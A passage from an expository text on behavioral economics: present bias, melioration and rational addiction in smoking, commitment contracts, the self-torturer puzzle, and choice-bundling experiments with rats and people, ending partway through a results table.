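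López (2004), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, replies that this result depends on which of several self-consistent sets of beliefs the person holds. Suppose the sophisticated person believes instead that they will stay off cigarettes for good unless they smoke today. Smoking today then leads to a lifetime of smoking, whose harm counts as 5.85, so they abstain, and the belief comes true. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the pessimistic beliefs because they follow if the person knows which year of life will be their last. Smoking in that year does no later harm, so the person expects to smoke then and reasons backwards from there. Few people think about cigarettes this way, and López's alternative seems at least as natural.

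O'Donoghue and Rabin do not think this kind of fatalism explains many real addictions, because the appeal of starting usually fades with age. They conclude that self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only in people who are at least partly naive. Their example is someone who otherwise wouldn't want to smoke but finds it painful to abstain during a bad year, such as the year of a divorce. If the pain of getting through that year without cigarettes is 1, a person without present bias can lose at most 1 over a lifetime. With the same β and δ as before, a sophisticated person can lose at most 2, but a naive one can lose 11, nearly all of it from failing to quit after the bad year ends.

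### A trap that needs no impatience

The second explanation applies even if the smoker is patient. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (1993), Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues study people who always choose the option with the greater reward at the moment and ignore how that choice changes later rewards. They call this melioration. Richard Herrnstein, whose experiments with pigeons led to the matching law, had already developed this idea with Drazen Prelec in *Melioration* (1991). Economists took the term "internality" from the 1993 work.

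In a game of many rounds, a player chooses between A and B each round. The payoff is 7 − 6x for A and 5 − 6x for B, where x is the share of the player's last ten choices that were A. In any round, A gives 2 more than B. But each choice of A counts toward x for the next ten rounds and lowers the payoff by 0.6 in each of them, whichever option the player then picks. Choosing A therefore adds 2 now and takes away 6 later. A player who always chooses A ends up with 1 a round, compared with 5 for a player who always chooses B.

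The table shows what happens to a player who switches after a long run of the other option.

| Round after switching | Payoff from A, after a long run of B | Payoff from B, after a long run of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A player who takes up A earns more in each of the first three or four rounds than they would have with B, and their running total stays ahead for seven. Once A's payoff has fallen to 1, going back to B looks like a mistake, because the first round of B pays −1 and five rounds bring in only 1 altogether, while five more rounds of A would bring in 5. A player who tries B for five rounds will conclude that it is worse. Similarly, a smoker who stops for a few days, feels terrible and decides that life without cigarettes is not for them has given up before the benefit of quitting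 could show.

Present bias as strong as that in the cigarette example would not produce this trap. With β at 0.5, the later cost of A counts as 3, which still exceeds the gain of 2, so an impatient player who understood the game would choose B. To choose A, they would need a β below one third. A player who discounted exponentially would have to discount payoffs by more than a fifth per round, which nobody does when a round takes a few seconds.

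Herrnstein and colleagues use μ (mu) for the weight a person gives to these later effects. A person with μ = 0 ignores them, which is pure melioration, and a person with μ = 1 takes full account of them. In this game a person chooses A if μ is below one third, the same threshold as for β. Present bias and melioration differ in what the person wants to do tomorrow. A present-biased smoker wants to abstain tomorrow, while a meliorating smoker expects tomorrow's cigarette to be better than going without, just as today's is, and so makes no plan to abstain.

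A player may also understand the payoffs but consider only one round at a time, which psychologists call narrow bracketing. Choosing in blocks of rounds helps only if the blocks are long enough. If the player must choose a single option for five rounds, A still gives the higher total, with 29 against 25 for someone coming from B and 5 against 1 for someone coming from A. Over eight rounds, B gives the higher total from either starting point, with 40 against 39.2 for someone coming from B and 8.8 against 8 for someone coming from A. A smoker who reviews the habit every evening may therefore never find a reason to stop, though they might find one immediately if they compared a year of smoking with a year without it.

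We would expect addicts who meliorate to become more attached to the habit as it harms them more. Herrnstein and colleagues illustrate this with a workaholic. Long hours damage the person's family life, which makes evenings at home less pleasant and work comparatively more attractive. The process stops only when an hour at home and an hour at work feel equally good, by which time both are worse than they needed to be.

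### Pigeons' mistakes, made by students

An experiment Herrnstein and others published in 1986 resembled the game above, except that the keys controlled waiting time. Seventeen people had ten minutes to press either of two keys, and each press earned two cents. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than the wait after key 2, but both waits grew with the share of the last ten presses that had gone to key 1. The best strategy was to press only key 2, and pressing only key 1 earned 67% as much. Despite a hundred practice presses, none of the seventeen found the best strategy, and sixteen pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% of them pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

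People did better when the keys controlled the value of the coins. In the first experiment of the 1993 paper, 64 people worked a "money machine" on a computer screen that dropped coins from a left or a right hopper. The best strategy was to choose the right hopper about 86% of the time, and a pure meliorator would have settled at about 20%. On average, people chose it between 70% and 80% of the time when payoffs depended on the last six choices, and between 60% and 70% when payoffs depended on the last twenty. They also improved during the session. This suggests that much of the problem was failing to notice how their choices affected later payoffs, which is harder to see when each choice has a small effect spread over many later ones.

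A second experiment, with sixteen people, imitated a treat that quickly loses its appeal, like caviar. It was best to choose the treat about a third of the time, but melioration would have led people to choose it three quarters of the time. People who started with the twenty-choice version went nearly three quarters of the way from the best share to the meliorating one. Those who did that version after practicing with the shorter one went only about halfway.

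These experiments show that how badly people fall into such traps depends greatly on how easily they can see the effect of a choice. A smoker is in a worse position than any of the participants, since the effects of one cigarette are tiny and arrive over decades. But ignorance isn't the complete explanation even in the laboratory, because telling people how to maximise their earnings only partly cured them of melioration. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people can also be drawn to the better-paying option against their own judgement, as someone may find overwork irresistible while knowing that it is too much. People also did worse when their choices controlled the speed of payment rather than its size. A wait is unpleasant immediately in a way that a smaller coin is not, so some of what looks like melioration may be impatience.

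### The addict who foresees everything

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed in 1988 that addicts might not be making a mistake. Their theory of rational addiction starts from two facts about addictive goods. The more a person has consumed, the more they want now (reinforcement), and the less well off they are at any given level of consumption (tolerance). Becker and Murphy assume that the person knows both facts, discounts exponentially, and weighs the future harm from addiction when deciding whether to smoke each cigarette. Such a person smokes only if they judge that the pleasure outweighs that harm.

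In the daily example, a rational addict would refuse a cigarette that brings a pleasure of 6 and a harm of 10, but would smoke every day if the pleasure were 12. The theory can also explain a smoker whose life looks miserable. If we remove the present bias from O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, set δ to 0.8 and raise the first year's pleasure to 9, a person who is already hooked would lose 12 by quitting and only 10 by smoking for ever, so they continue. Starting was worth it too, because the later loss counted as 8 in the first year, less than the pleasure of 9. From the second year on, they are worse off every year than someone who never smoked, and they may well say that they wish they had never begun. But they are following the plan they made at the start, and Caplin and Leahy's argument about hindsight implies that their regret doesn't show the plan was wrong.

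Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) argue in *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* that Becker and Murphy explain habits, in which past consumption makes the next helping more attractive, but not addiction. Addicts, they say, also spend effort and money trying to consume less in future, so a contented addict is a contradiction. This dispute is partly about the word "addiction", but many smokers do things that a person with a consistent plan has no reason to do. The economist Thomas Schelling, who struggled to give up smoking himself, observed that people trying to quit often destroy their cigarettes and then go out to buy more.

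Another objection concerns how people become addicted. Becker and Murphy show that it can be best for someone already hooked to remain so, and suggest that events such as a divorce start the habit. O'Donoghue and Rabin reply that a person who foresaw everything would accept a lifelong addiction only if getting through the event without cigarettes were at least as bad as the addiction. In later versions of the theory, some people may experiment without knowing how easily they will get hooked, and those who become addicted then make the best choices they can given the addiction. This is a reasonable account of why many people start smoking, but it explains repeated attempts to quit less well.

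The table sets out what the three theories predict.

| | Present bias | Melioration | Rational addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for next month | Stop | Carry on | Whatever is best, and the smoker keeps to it |
| Regret | On every day except the day of the cigarette | Only after noticing what smoking does to later days | None that the smoker did not foresee |
| Failed attempts to quit | Common, because the plan changes on the day | Short trials that seem to show quitting is worse | Only from bad luck or new information |
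| Response to a tax rise announced for later | Some cut now, but little from someone who expects to quit soon | None until the price changes | A cut now |
| Willing to pay for restrictions on themselves | Yes, if sophisticated | No | No |

### What smokers do before a tax rises

A rational addict should smoke less as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, because smoking now would make them want more cigarettes when the price is higher. Becker, Grossman and Murphy tested this in 1994 with annual cigarette sales in American states, and found that sales were lower when the next year's price was higher. Many economists took this as support for rational addiction.

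Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the smokers in that study could have foreseen the tax increases. Legislatures passed only eight of 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 as much as a year ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi repeated the analysis and allowed each state its own trend over time, the result changed sign. They therefore looked at the weeks or months between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. Sales figures are misleading here because people stock up. In California, sales rose from 6.7 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.7 in December, just before the tax went from 10 to 35 cents, and then fell to about 6.

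American birth certificates offered a way round the problem, since most states recorded how much each mother smoked. With about four million births a year, there was enough data to follow smoking month by month in each state. Mothers smoked less after a tax increase became law but before cigarette prices rose, and the reduction was about as large as their eventual response to a tax already in force. Pure melioration cannot explain this. The finding may not hold for all smokers, since women who are about to give birth may think about the future more than others do, but it shows that at least some smokers consider their future smoking when deciding how much to smoke now.

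But people who look ahead don't always keep to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model and found that the modified model also predicts a cut in smoking before the price goes up. In principle, comparing how strongly smokers respond to nearer and more distant price changes could distinguish the two models, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise to do so.

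O'Donoghue and Rabin found a hint of naivety in Becker, Grossman and Murphy's earlier study. For a consistent smoker with a yearly δ of 0.95, a permanent price rise should matter about twenty times as much as a one-year rise, because the smoker expects to pay it for life. A naive smoker who always expects to quit within the year should respond equally to both. Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated that the permanent rise had only 1.2 to 1.35 times the effect of the temporary one. Rational addiction fits this result only if smokers discount the future by between 56% and 223% a year. Naivety about a small present bias is a simpler explanation. Still, the support is weak, because Gruber and Köszegi found these estimates fragile, and O'Donoghue and Rabin call their own treatment of prices crude.

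*Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* estimated demand separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others. Smokers who were more addicted responded more to price in the long run. As a group, smokers discount delayed money more steeply than non-smokers do, but rational addiction predicts the same difference, because a person who cares little about the future has less reason to avoid a habit whose harms come late. Comparing long-term smokers with people who have never smoked also cannot show whether the impatience came before the smoking.

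The choice between the theories matters for tax policy. If smokers have already weighed the harm to themselves, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi put the harm to the smoker at about $30 a pack, a hundred times the estimated harm to others. A corrective tax needs to cover only the part of the $30 that present bias leads the smoker to neglect, but even a modest bias raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. Gruber writes in *Smoking’s ‘Internalities’* that little evidence supports the traditional model. Smokers' responses to price fit both models, so the evidence against the traditional one must come mainly from smokers who plan to quit and don't.

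Gruber and Köszegi accept that a consistent person might try to quit several times, either to find out how hard it is or in the hope of hitting on an easy week, but they find it implausible that anyone would need so many attempts to learn this. Ainslie and colleagues, citing Schelling and the psychologist Gene Heyman, say that most addicts reach stable abstinence or controlled use, but only after a series of failures that teach them which policies leave loopholes, rather than just how hard quitting is. A smoker who promises to pay friends a fine if they catch him smoking, for instance, may end up taking trips out of town alone. If Ainslie and colleagues are right, a failed attempt can be useful to a person struggling with present bias, and the number of failures makes the problem look more hopeless than it is.

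### Staking money on a urine test

Whether smokers want restrictions on themselves distinguishes the theories better than how they respond to prices. Suppose the smoker in the cigarette example can arrange in advance to lose a sum later if they smoke today. The later loss counts at half its value, so any sum above 2 would stop them. A present-biased smoker who knows this would gladly agree the day before. A rational addict would gain nothing from the arrangement, and a meliorator would see no need for it.

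Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract of this kind with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The trial included 2,000 smokers whom the bank's staff had approached. The bank offered some of them an account that they would open with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar, and add to over six months. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months the bank tested the client's urine for traces of nicotine. Clients who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the others' savings to charity.

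Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Yet only 29 of the 83 passed the test.

Of the smokers who signed, 74% expected to quit within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. They were also more likely to say they tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, though this difference is less clear after adjusting for other characteristics. These differences suggest that many were sophisticated enough to want a commitment device but too naive to judge how strong it had to be. In the example, someone who believes their β is 0.55 will think that a stake of 1 is enough to stop them. If it is really 0.5, they will smoke anyway and lose the stake. Nine in ten clients opened their accounts with the minimum deposit, and those who later failed to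 quit soon stopped adding money.

To measure whether the contract helped, Giné and colleagues compared everyone who was offered it, including those who declined, with a control group who were not. This avoids crediting the contract with the successes of people who were determined to quit anyway. A year after the start, the bank ran a surprise test with no deposits at stake. People who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass, depending on how one counts those who were not tested. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, so the offer raised the rate by more than a third.

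That is a large effect for a bank account, and the estimate is probably somewhat too high. Only 21 of the 83 clients passed at twelve months. Even if all 21 quit because of the contract, they would account for a difference of only 2.7 points among the 781. The rest must be due to chance or to the offer helping some people who turned it down, and the estimate is imprecise enough that chance alone could explain it. Most clients also got weekly visits from a deposit collector, and one woman who quit thought these reminders had helped her. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from the threat of losing money.

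Another group of smokers was offered pocket-sized cards with pictures of things like diseased lungs and bad teeth. Almost everyone accepted a card, but the cards had no significant effect on quitting. If smokers kept smoking mainly because they overlooked the harm, a vivid reminder might have helped more. But this was a weak test, since only 6% said a year later that they were using the cards to help them resist smoking.

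The low take-up is harder to interpret than the effect. It could mean that few smokers are present-biased, that most are naive, or that they did not trust a bank whose staff had stopped them in the street. Ericson and Laibson list as an open question why people usually pay so little for pure commitment, even in experiments designed to measure the demand. Gruber and Köszegi also see a difficulty in supplying commitment. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote to clients who had changed their minds. Smoking is also hard to prove in court, so a private contract is easy to cheat on.

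When a contract with an end date is over, the smoker faces the original daily choice again. Of the 29 clients who passed at six months, 14 passed again at twelve. A woman who worked in a bar told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her turn down the cigarettes customers kept offering. She stayed off them for a year, but started again soon afterwards and was smoking about twenty a day. She tentatively planned to quit within the next year.

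## The self-torturer, who takes a thousand steps too small to feel

The smokers in the last section gave later harm too little weight or overlooked it. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes someone who makes neither mistake and still reaches a terrible outcome.

The self-torturer wears a device that passes an electric current through their body, and they can't take it off. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (no current) to 1,000 (excruciating pain). Once a week, they may try all the settings and then move the dial up by one. Each move earns them $10,000, but they can never permanently return to a lower setting. The increments are so small that they can't feel the difference between one setting and the next.

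The offer looks good every week because it brings $10,000 and no change the person can feel. After a thousand weeks, a little over nineteen years, they have $10 million and would give it all back to return to 0. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's view that most people are in a similar position. One more bite won't make anyone look fatter, but many bites will, and Quinn suggested that puffs of smoke and moments of idleness may add up in the same way.

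### Preferences that go round in a circle

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000. But they also prefer 0 to 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever setting they have, there is another they would rather have.

No way of valuing the settings can produce this cycle. Let V(n) be how good it is, all things considered, to stay at setting n for life. The thousand changes in V must add up to V(1,000) − V(0). If that total is negative, at least one step made the person worse off. Standard decision theory therefore treats the cycle as a mistake. Quinn's difficulty was that it seems perfectly sensible to take $10,000 for a step one cannot feel.

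Discounting does not cause this cycle, which would be the same for someone who cared about every future year as much as the present one. The self-torturer prefers finishing at 58 to finishing at 57, both at the outset and on reaching 57. Unlike the smoker who means to quit tomorrow, they want to take next week's step as well as this week's. They are not meliorating either, since they know exactly where the series leads. Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* quotes a passage in which Quinn says that the problem is not a lack of willpower.

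### Planning to stop at 25

Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Asgeirsson explains in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that this means giving up the orthodox idea that a rational person treats each moment as a fresh start and changes plans whenever that would better serve their preferences.

Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25. Once there, they can get another $10,000 by moving to 26, and they won't feel the difference. They had the same reason to move from 24 to 25. If they go on to 26 and stop there, they are richer than planned and feel no worse, so it is hard to say what they did wrong.

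The philosopher Michael Bratman defends keeping to the plan because someone who abandons it can expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that a rational person has an excellent reason to stop somewhere after 25, since the last setting is unbearable. They are right about an ideally rational person, but for anyone else Bratman's warning is a prediction of what will happen. Someone who has already passed three planned stopping points should probably believe it.

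Choosing a good number at the start is also hard. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that people can't learn from briefly trying a setting what it would be like to live with that pain for decades, or how much they would enjoy the money while in pain. They can find this out only as they go along. A sensible plan therefore has to allow changes based on what the person learns, but not on the thought that one more step won't hurt. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, suggests judging people's choices by the plan it would have been reasonable for them to adopt.

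### Whether a step can really go unfelt

Another response is that some of the steps do make a difference. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self Torture and Group Beneficence*, have the person try the settings many times in different orders and describe each one. The person might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Since the descriptions of settings 0 and 1,000 are completely different, the frequencies must change somewhere in between. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the person may care only about how they feel now. But the device stays on for life, so the frequencies are a fair guide to what the person is agreeing to.

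Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that Quinn's story contradicts itself. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 is painless too. Their argument doesn't assume that people have unlimited powers of perception. If the voltage rises in tiny steps, one of them will change the reading even on a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Two neighbouring settings may still seem identical when a person compares them from memory.

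In one of their examples, the person feels slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. Nobody would notice the difference from one week to the next, but over forty years it adds up to 146 more days of slight discomfort. The $10,000 for that step works out at about $68 a day, which many people would accept. If a later step turned great pain into very great pain for the same number of days, $68 a day would look like a bad bargain.

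This defeats the version of the puzzle in which the steps make no difference. In a version by the philosopher Erik Carlson, each step may hurt slightly more, but never enough that avoiding it seems worth giving up $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this judgement to the shortcut Rubinstein described for choices between dates, in which people ignore a feature on which two options look alike and decide by the other feature.

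The shortcut easily produces cycles. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer cares most about intelligence but treats a one-point gap as no difference. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third, both on experience, but the third to the first on intelligence. The psychologist Amos Tversky led people into cycles like this in experiments, and when he pointed this out, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

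Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest avoiding the shortcut by comparing each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. The person might decide that living at setting 11 with the $110,000 it brings is as good as having $60,000 at setting 0. They might pay $50,000 to stay at 0 rather than go to setting 749. Pricing every setting this way rules out a cycle. It should also identify a good range of settings, but few people could price a lifetime of pain accurately enough to rank 100 against 101.

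### Books and heaps of stones

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the search for a best setting is misguided. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. Finishing the book takes many sessions of work, but no single session is necessary. At almost any moment the writer could read one more newspaper article and still finish, but a writer who always did so would never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this a vague project, meaning that it has no definite point of completion and depends on a pattern of actions over time. Buying milk on the way home past seven shops is different, because someone who has skipped the first six must stop at the seventh.

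On their view, a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and permits working on it at particular moments even when the person would prefer to do something else. The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. They must stop at a setting that is acceptable for both projects, and settings 25 and 26 may each qualify. If they go too far, the series of steps is irrational as a whole, even though no single step was.

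Tenenbaum and Raffman use a single choice to show why the series matters. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain and is offered $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems reasonable, even if his pain already matches a setting at which the self-torturer should have stopped. Standard theory has to treat Barry's choice and the self-torturer's alike if the pain and money are the same.

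*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that people's interests are usually graded rather than vague. A writer wants a better book, and wants it sooner, rather than aiming for a vague standard of "good enough". This seems even truer of pain, since people want less of it however little they have. If so, each step can do a small harm of its own, which standard theory can weigh against the money.

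Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends standard theory with the example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a heap of stones that marks a path. One stone never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so the shepherd keeps putting off the work and never starts. In Elson's precise version of the case, a cairn needs exactly 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move and nightfall is ten hours away, so the shepherd should rest for two and a half hours and then start. If "cairn" is vague, nobody can say exactly when to start, but it is still false that waiting never matters.

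Elson thinks the self-torturer faces a version of the ancient sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. Early steps are clearly worth taking and late ones clearly aren't, but in between it is unclear whether the next step is worth it. The person should simply pick a point in that range to stop.

Asgeirsson replies that the puzzle is not a true sorites. We accept each step with a heap because of a general principle that one grain can't matter, whereas we can supposedly check each of the self-torturer's steps separately and see that the money outweighs the pain. But the dispute is about whether the money outweighs the pain at every step, and the $68-a-day calculation is a reason to doubt that it does. Elson's answer is therefore convincing if the steps hurt a little. He admits that it doesn't solve the version in which they are imperceptible, though Voorhoeve and Binmore's argument suggests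 that no such series could exist.

### How little the exact setting matters

Budolfson compares the self-torturer's best setting to the best level of pollution in economics, where one more unit would bring more harm than benefit. In the table's invented example, the total harm from pain at setting n is as bad for the person as losing 50 × n² dollars.

| Setting | Money received | Harm from pain | Net value | Effect of one more step |
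|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | +$9,950 |
| 50 | $500,000 | $125,000 | $375,000 | +$4,950 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | −$50 |
| 110 | $1,100,000 | $605,000 | $495,000 | −$1,050 |
| 150 | $1,500,000 | $1,125,000 | $375,000 | −$5,050 |
| 200 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $0 | −$10,050 |
| 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $50,000,000 | −$40,000,000 | |

The best setting is 100, but every setting from 90 to 110 has a value within 1% of the best. Budolfson considers a person who knows they are at the best setting and gets a single offer to go one step higher. Many people would think it reasonable to accept. In this example they would be wrong by only $50, so the intuition is weak evidence against standard theory. The disagreement is more serious at 150, where a single isolated step would still feel like free money but would bring a net loss of $5,050.

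### Choosing well without straightening out the circle

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou accepts that a rational person can have cyclic preferences. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she argues that people also sort options into categories such as terrible, good and fantastic. As Budolfson explains her view, a rational self-torturer must not end up in a lower category than they could have reached. They should stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though they would prefer the next setting wherever they stop.

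Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that preferences alone can rule out the terrible settings if we apply them to the whole series at once. She uses a rule that excludes option A if the self-torturer prefers some option B to A and to every option less preferred than A. The self-torturer may prefer setting 1,000 to 999 and a few others just below it, but prefers a setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money to all of them, including 1,000. The rule excludes 1,000 and leaves several moderate settings, without choosing between them.

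Andreou has also argued that preference loops can sustain procrastination. A student may always prefer to start an essay one day later, because one day makes no difference to the result, yet prefer starting today to never starting. Asking a student in January whether they would rather start on 10 or 11 March can show whether they are caught in such a loop or present-biased. If delay does noticeable harm, a present-biased student chooses the 10th and changes their mind when it arrives. A student caught in a loop chooses the 11th even in January, so committing in advance to whichever of two neighbouring days they prefer won't help. They need to compare dates weeks apart.

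Tenenbaum and Raffman note that the self-torturer would also never choose the last setting if they had to pick one of all the settings in a single decision. That decision would prevent the disaster without making them any more patient, but it would give them little reason to prefer setting 100 to 101. A smoker who wants to quit has an obvious target of zero cigarettes. In the table's example, stopping at zero would cost the self-torturer half a million dollars in net value, so they have to settle on a setting that they can't justify choosing over the next one.

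## Rats, students and smokers choosing several rewards at once

Deciding the whole series at once would save the self-torturer from the worst settings. It may also lead people who discount the future steeply to wait for rewards they would not wait for if they chose one at a time. Ainslie derived this prediction from the hyperbolic curve, and researchers have tested it on rats, students and smokers.

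### The arithmetic of three pairs

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, illustrate the idea with a choice between $500 now and $1,000 in a year. A person who discounts hyperbolically with a k of 0.003 per day values the $1,000 at 1,000/(1 + 0.003 × 365), or about $477, so they take the $500.

Now suppose the person gets the same offer every year for three years. They must choose today whether to take the smaller reward every time or the larger one every time. The table shows what each reward is worth to them today.

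| Pair | $500 at the earlier date | $1,000 a year after that | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or in 1 year | $500.00 | $477.33 | −$22.67 |
| In 1 or 2 years | $238.66 | $313.48 | +$74.82 |
| In 2 or 3 years | $156.74 | $233.37 | +$76.63 |
| All three pairs | $895.40 | $1,024.18 | +$128.78 |

The person now prefers to wait, although k and the amounts haven't changed. Waiting for the first $1,000 still looks like a loss of about $23, but the gains from waiting in the other two pairs outweigh it. In those pairs the person already prefers the larger reward, because both dates lie on the flatter part of the curve. Bundling two pairs would have been enough to make the person wait. Laibson's worker was bundling in the same way when they had to fix one level of effort for a hundred days and chose almost the planned level.

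The person would like a third option even better: taking the $500 now and waiting on both later occasions, which is worth 500 + 313.48 + 233.37, or $1,046.85. A smoker who smokes today and plans to quit tomorrow is making the same kind of plan. Bundling helps only if something rules that plan out, as an experimenter can by making one choice count for the whole series. The evidence that people treat their choices as tied when nobody makes them do so is much weaker.

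Even firmly tying choices together doesn't always make a person wait for the larger reward. If that reward were $600 instead of $1,000, the same person would wait only if the series included more than three hundred yearly pairs. Bundling is most useful for people who are already close to waiting, or who give up a lot by not waiting.

### Why an exponential discounter gains nothing

Take any pair in such a series, with a smaller reward S at time t and a larger reward L that comes d days later. For an exponential discounter, the gain from waiting is

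L × δ^(t + d) − S × δ^t = δ^t × (L × δ^d − S).

The expression in brackets depends only on the two amounts and the time between them, so it is the same for every pair. The factor δ^t differs between pairs but is always positive. The total gain from waiting across the series is therefore the bracket multiplied by the sum of the δ^t factors, and it has the same sign as the bracket. If the bracket is negative, the person takes the smaller reward whether they are making a single choice or choosing for a series of any length. If it is positive, they wait in both cases.

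For example, an exponential discounter who also values $1,000 in a year at $477 would value the three smaller rewards at $853 and the three larger ones at $814. The larger rewards are worth 95.5% as much as the smaller ones, the same ratio as in the single pair. The proof requires identical pairs, because an exponential discounter might also change their answer if the later pairs offered better terms than the first.

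Stein and Madden write that only hyperbolic models and their close relatives predict an effect of bundling. This is correct as a contrast with exponential discounting, but simple present bias also predicts an effect. The smoker in the daily-cigarette example, for instance, would abstain if one choice had to cover just two days. Bundling can work on anyone heading for a preference reversal, meaning anyone who prefers the smaller reward in the first pair but, looking ahead, prefers the larger one in later pairs.

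The two formulas give different results if no reward is immediate. Suppose we move every date in Stein and Madden's example back by a week. The hyperbolic discounter still takes the smaller reward in a single pair, where its discounted value is $490 against $473 for the larger one, and still waits for the larger rewards when choosing for all the pairs at once. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter now multiplies every reward by the same β, so β drops out, the exponential proof applies, and bundling would not change the choice.

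Deciding in long blocks also helped the player in Herrnstein and colleagues' game, but only because the comparison then included each choice's effect on later payoffs. In bundling experiments, taking a reward today doesn't change what later rewards are worth, so any change in people's choices must come from how they value delay or how the experimenter presents the options.

### Sugar water, three helpings at a time

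Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested the prediction on eight rats. One lever gave 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water immediately, depending on the session, and the other gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each cycle lasted six seconds whichever lever the rat pressed, so choosing the quick reward did not bring the next choice sooner.

Each press produced one reward in half the sessions and, in the other half, the same reward three times in a row, one every six seconds, before the levers came back. The rats could stop when they had had enough. They made about 54 free choices per session when each choice produced one reward and about 19 when it produced three, so they drank about the same number of chosen rewards either way.

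A rat with a k of 1 per second should value a single delayed reward the same as 37.5 microlitres now. If each press decides three rewards, the hyperbolic formula raises this figure to about 51, while for a rat that discounts exponentially it would stay at 37.5. The eight rats chose the delayed reward more often in the bundled sessions. The difference was largest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres. With smaller or larger amounts, most rats strongly preferred one option whether or not the choices were bundled.

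Ainslie and Monterosso ran the single sessions first and last, with the bundled ones in between, so that practice would not favour either condition. The effect was clear in the first half of the 72 sessions (p < 0.001) and weaker in the second (p = 0.03). The study used only eight animals, but each made hundreds of choices under both conditions.

Other experiments with rats had more mixed results. In *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards*, Stein, Smits and colleagues (2013) gave different groups one, three or nine rewards per choice. Only the rats that received nine chose the larger, later reward significantly more often than the others. Those rats were also more patient afterwards, when each choice again brought a single reward. The hyperbolic formula doesn't predict this later patience, because it treats k as fixed. The rats may have got used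 to waiting.

The bundling calculation also assumes that an animal values a series of rewards at the sum of their discounted values. *Effects of multiple delayed rewards on delay discounting* (2003) tested this by measuring how each rat valued a single delayed reward, then adding a second reward after it. The sums predicted the rats' choices well overall. But the rats valued the delayed option less than predicted when the second reward came 8 or 16 seconds after the first, and more than predicted when it came immediately or after 4 seconds. Bundling relies on the distant rewards, which these rats weighted less than the formula does.

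These experiments show that tying choices together can make an animal wait more, even if it doesn't think about its future behavior. A rat only needs to learn what each lever brings. The experiments can't show that an animal or a person would tie choices together voluntarily.

### Splitting $1,000 into nine payments

Stein and Madden set out to fix a problem in most experiments on people. Someone who chooses for three occasions at once usually has three times as much money at stake, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. Earlier researchers might have mistaken this tendency, which psychologists call the magnitude effect, for an effect of bundling.

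Stein and Madden kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 and divided them into one, three or nine equal payments. With three payments, for example, a participant might choose between $166.67 now, in three weeks and in six weeks, and $333.33 in three, six and nine weeks. The computer lengthened the interval for the next question if the participant chose the larger amounts and shortened it otherwise. After five questions, it estimated the interval at which the two options were equally attractive.

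Stein and Madden recruited the 252 participants online, and each answered all three versions. The table shows the typical delay participants would accept for the larger payments, and the delays the two formulas predict for someone who would wait 266 days for a single payment.

| Payments per choice | Observed delay (days) | Hyperbolic prediction | Exponential prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 266 | 266 | 266 |
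| 3 | 443 | 407 | 266 |
| 9 | 715 | 653 | 266 |

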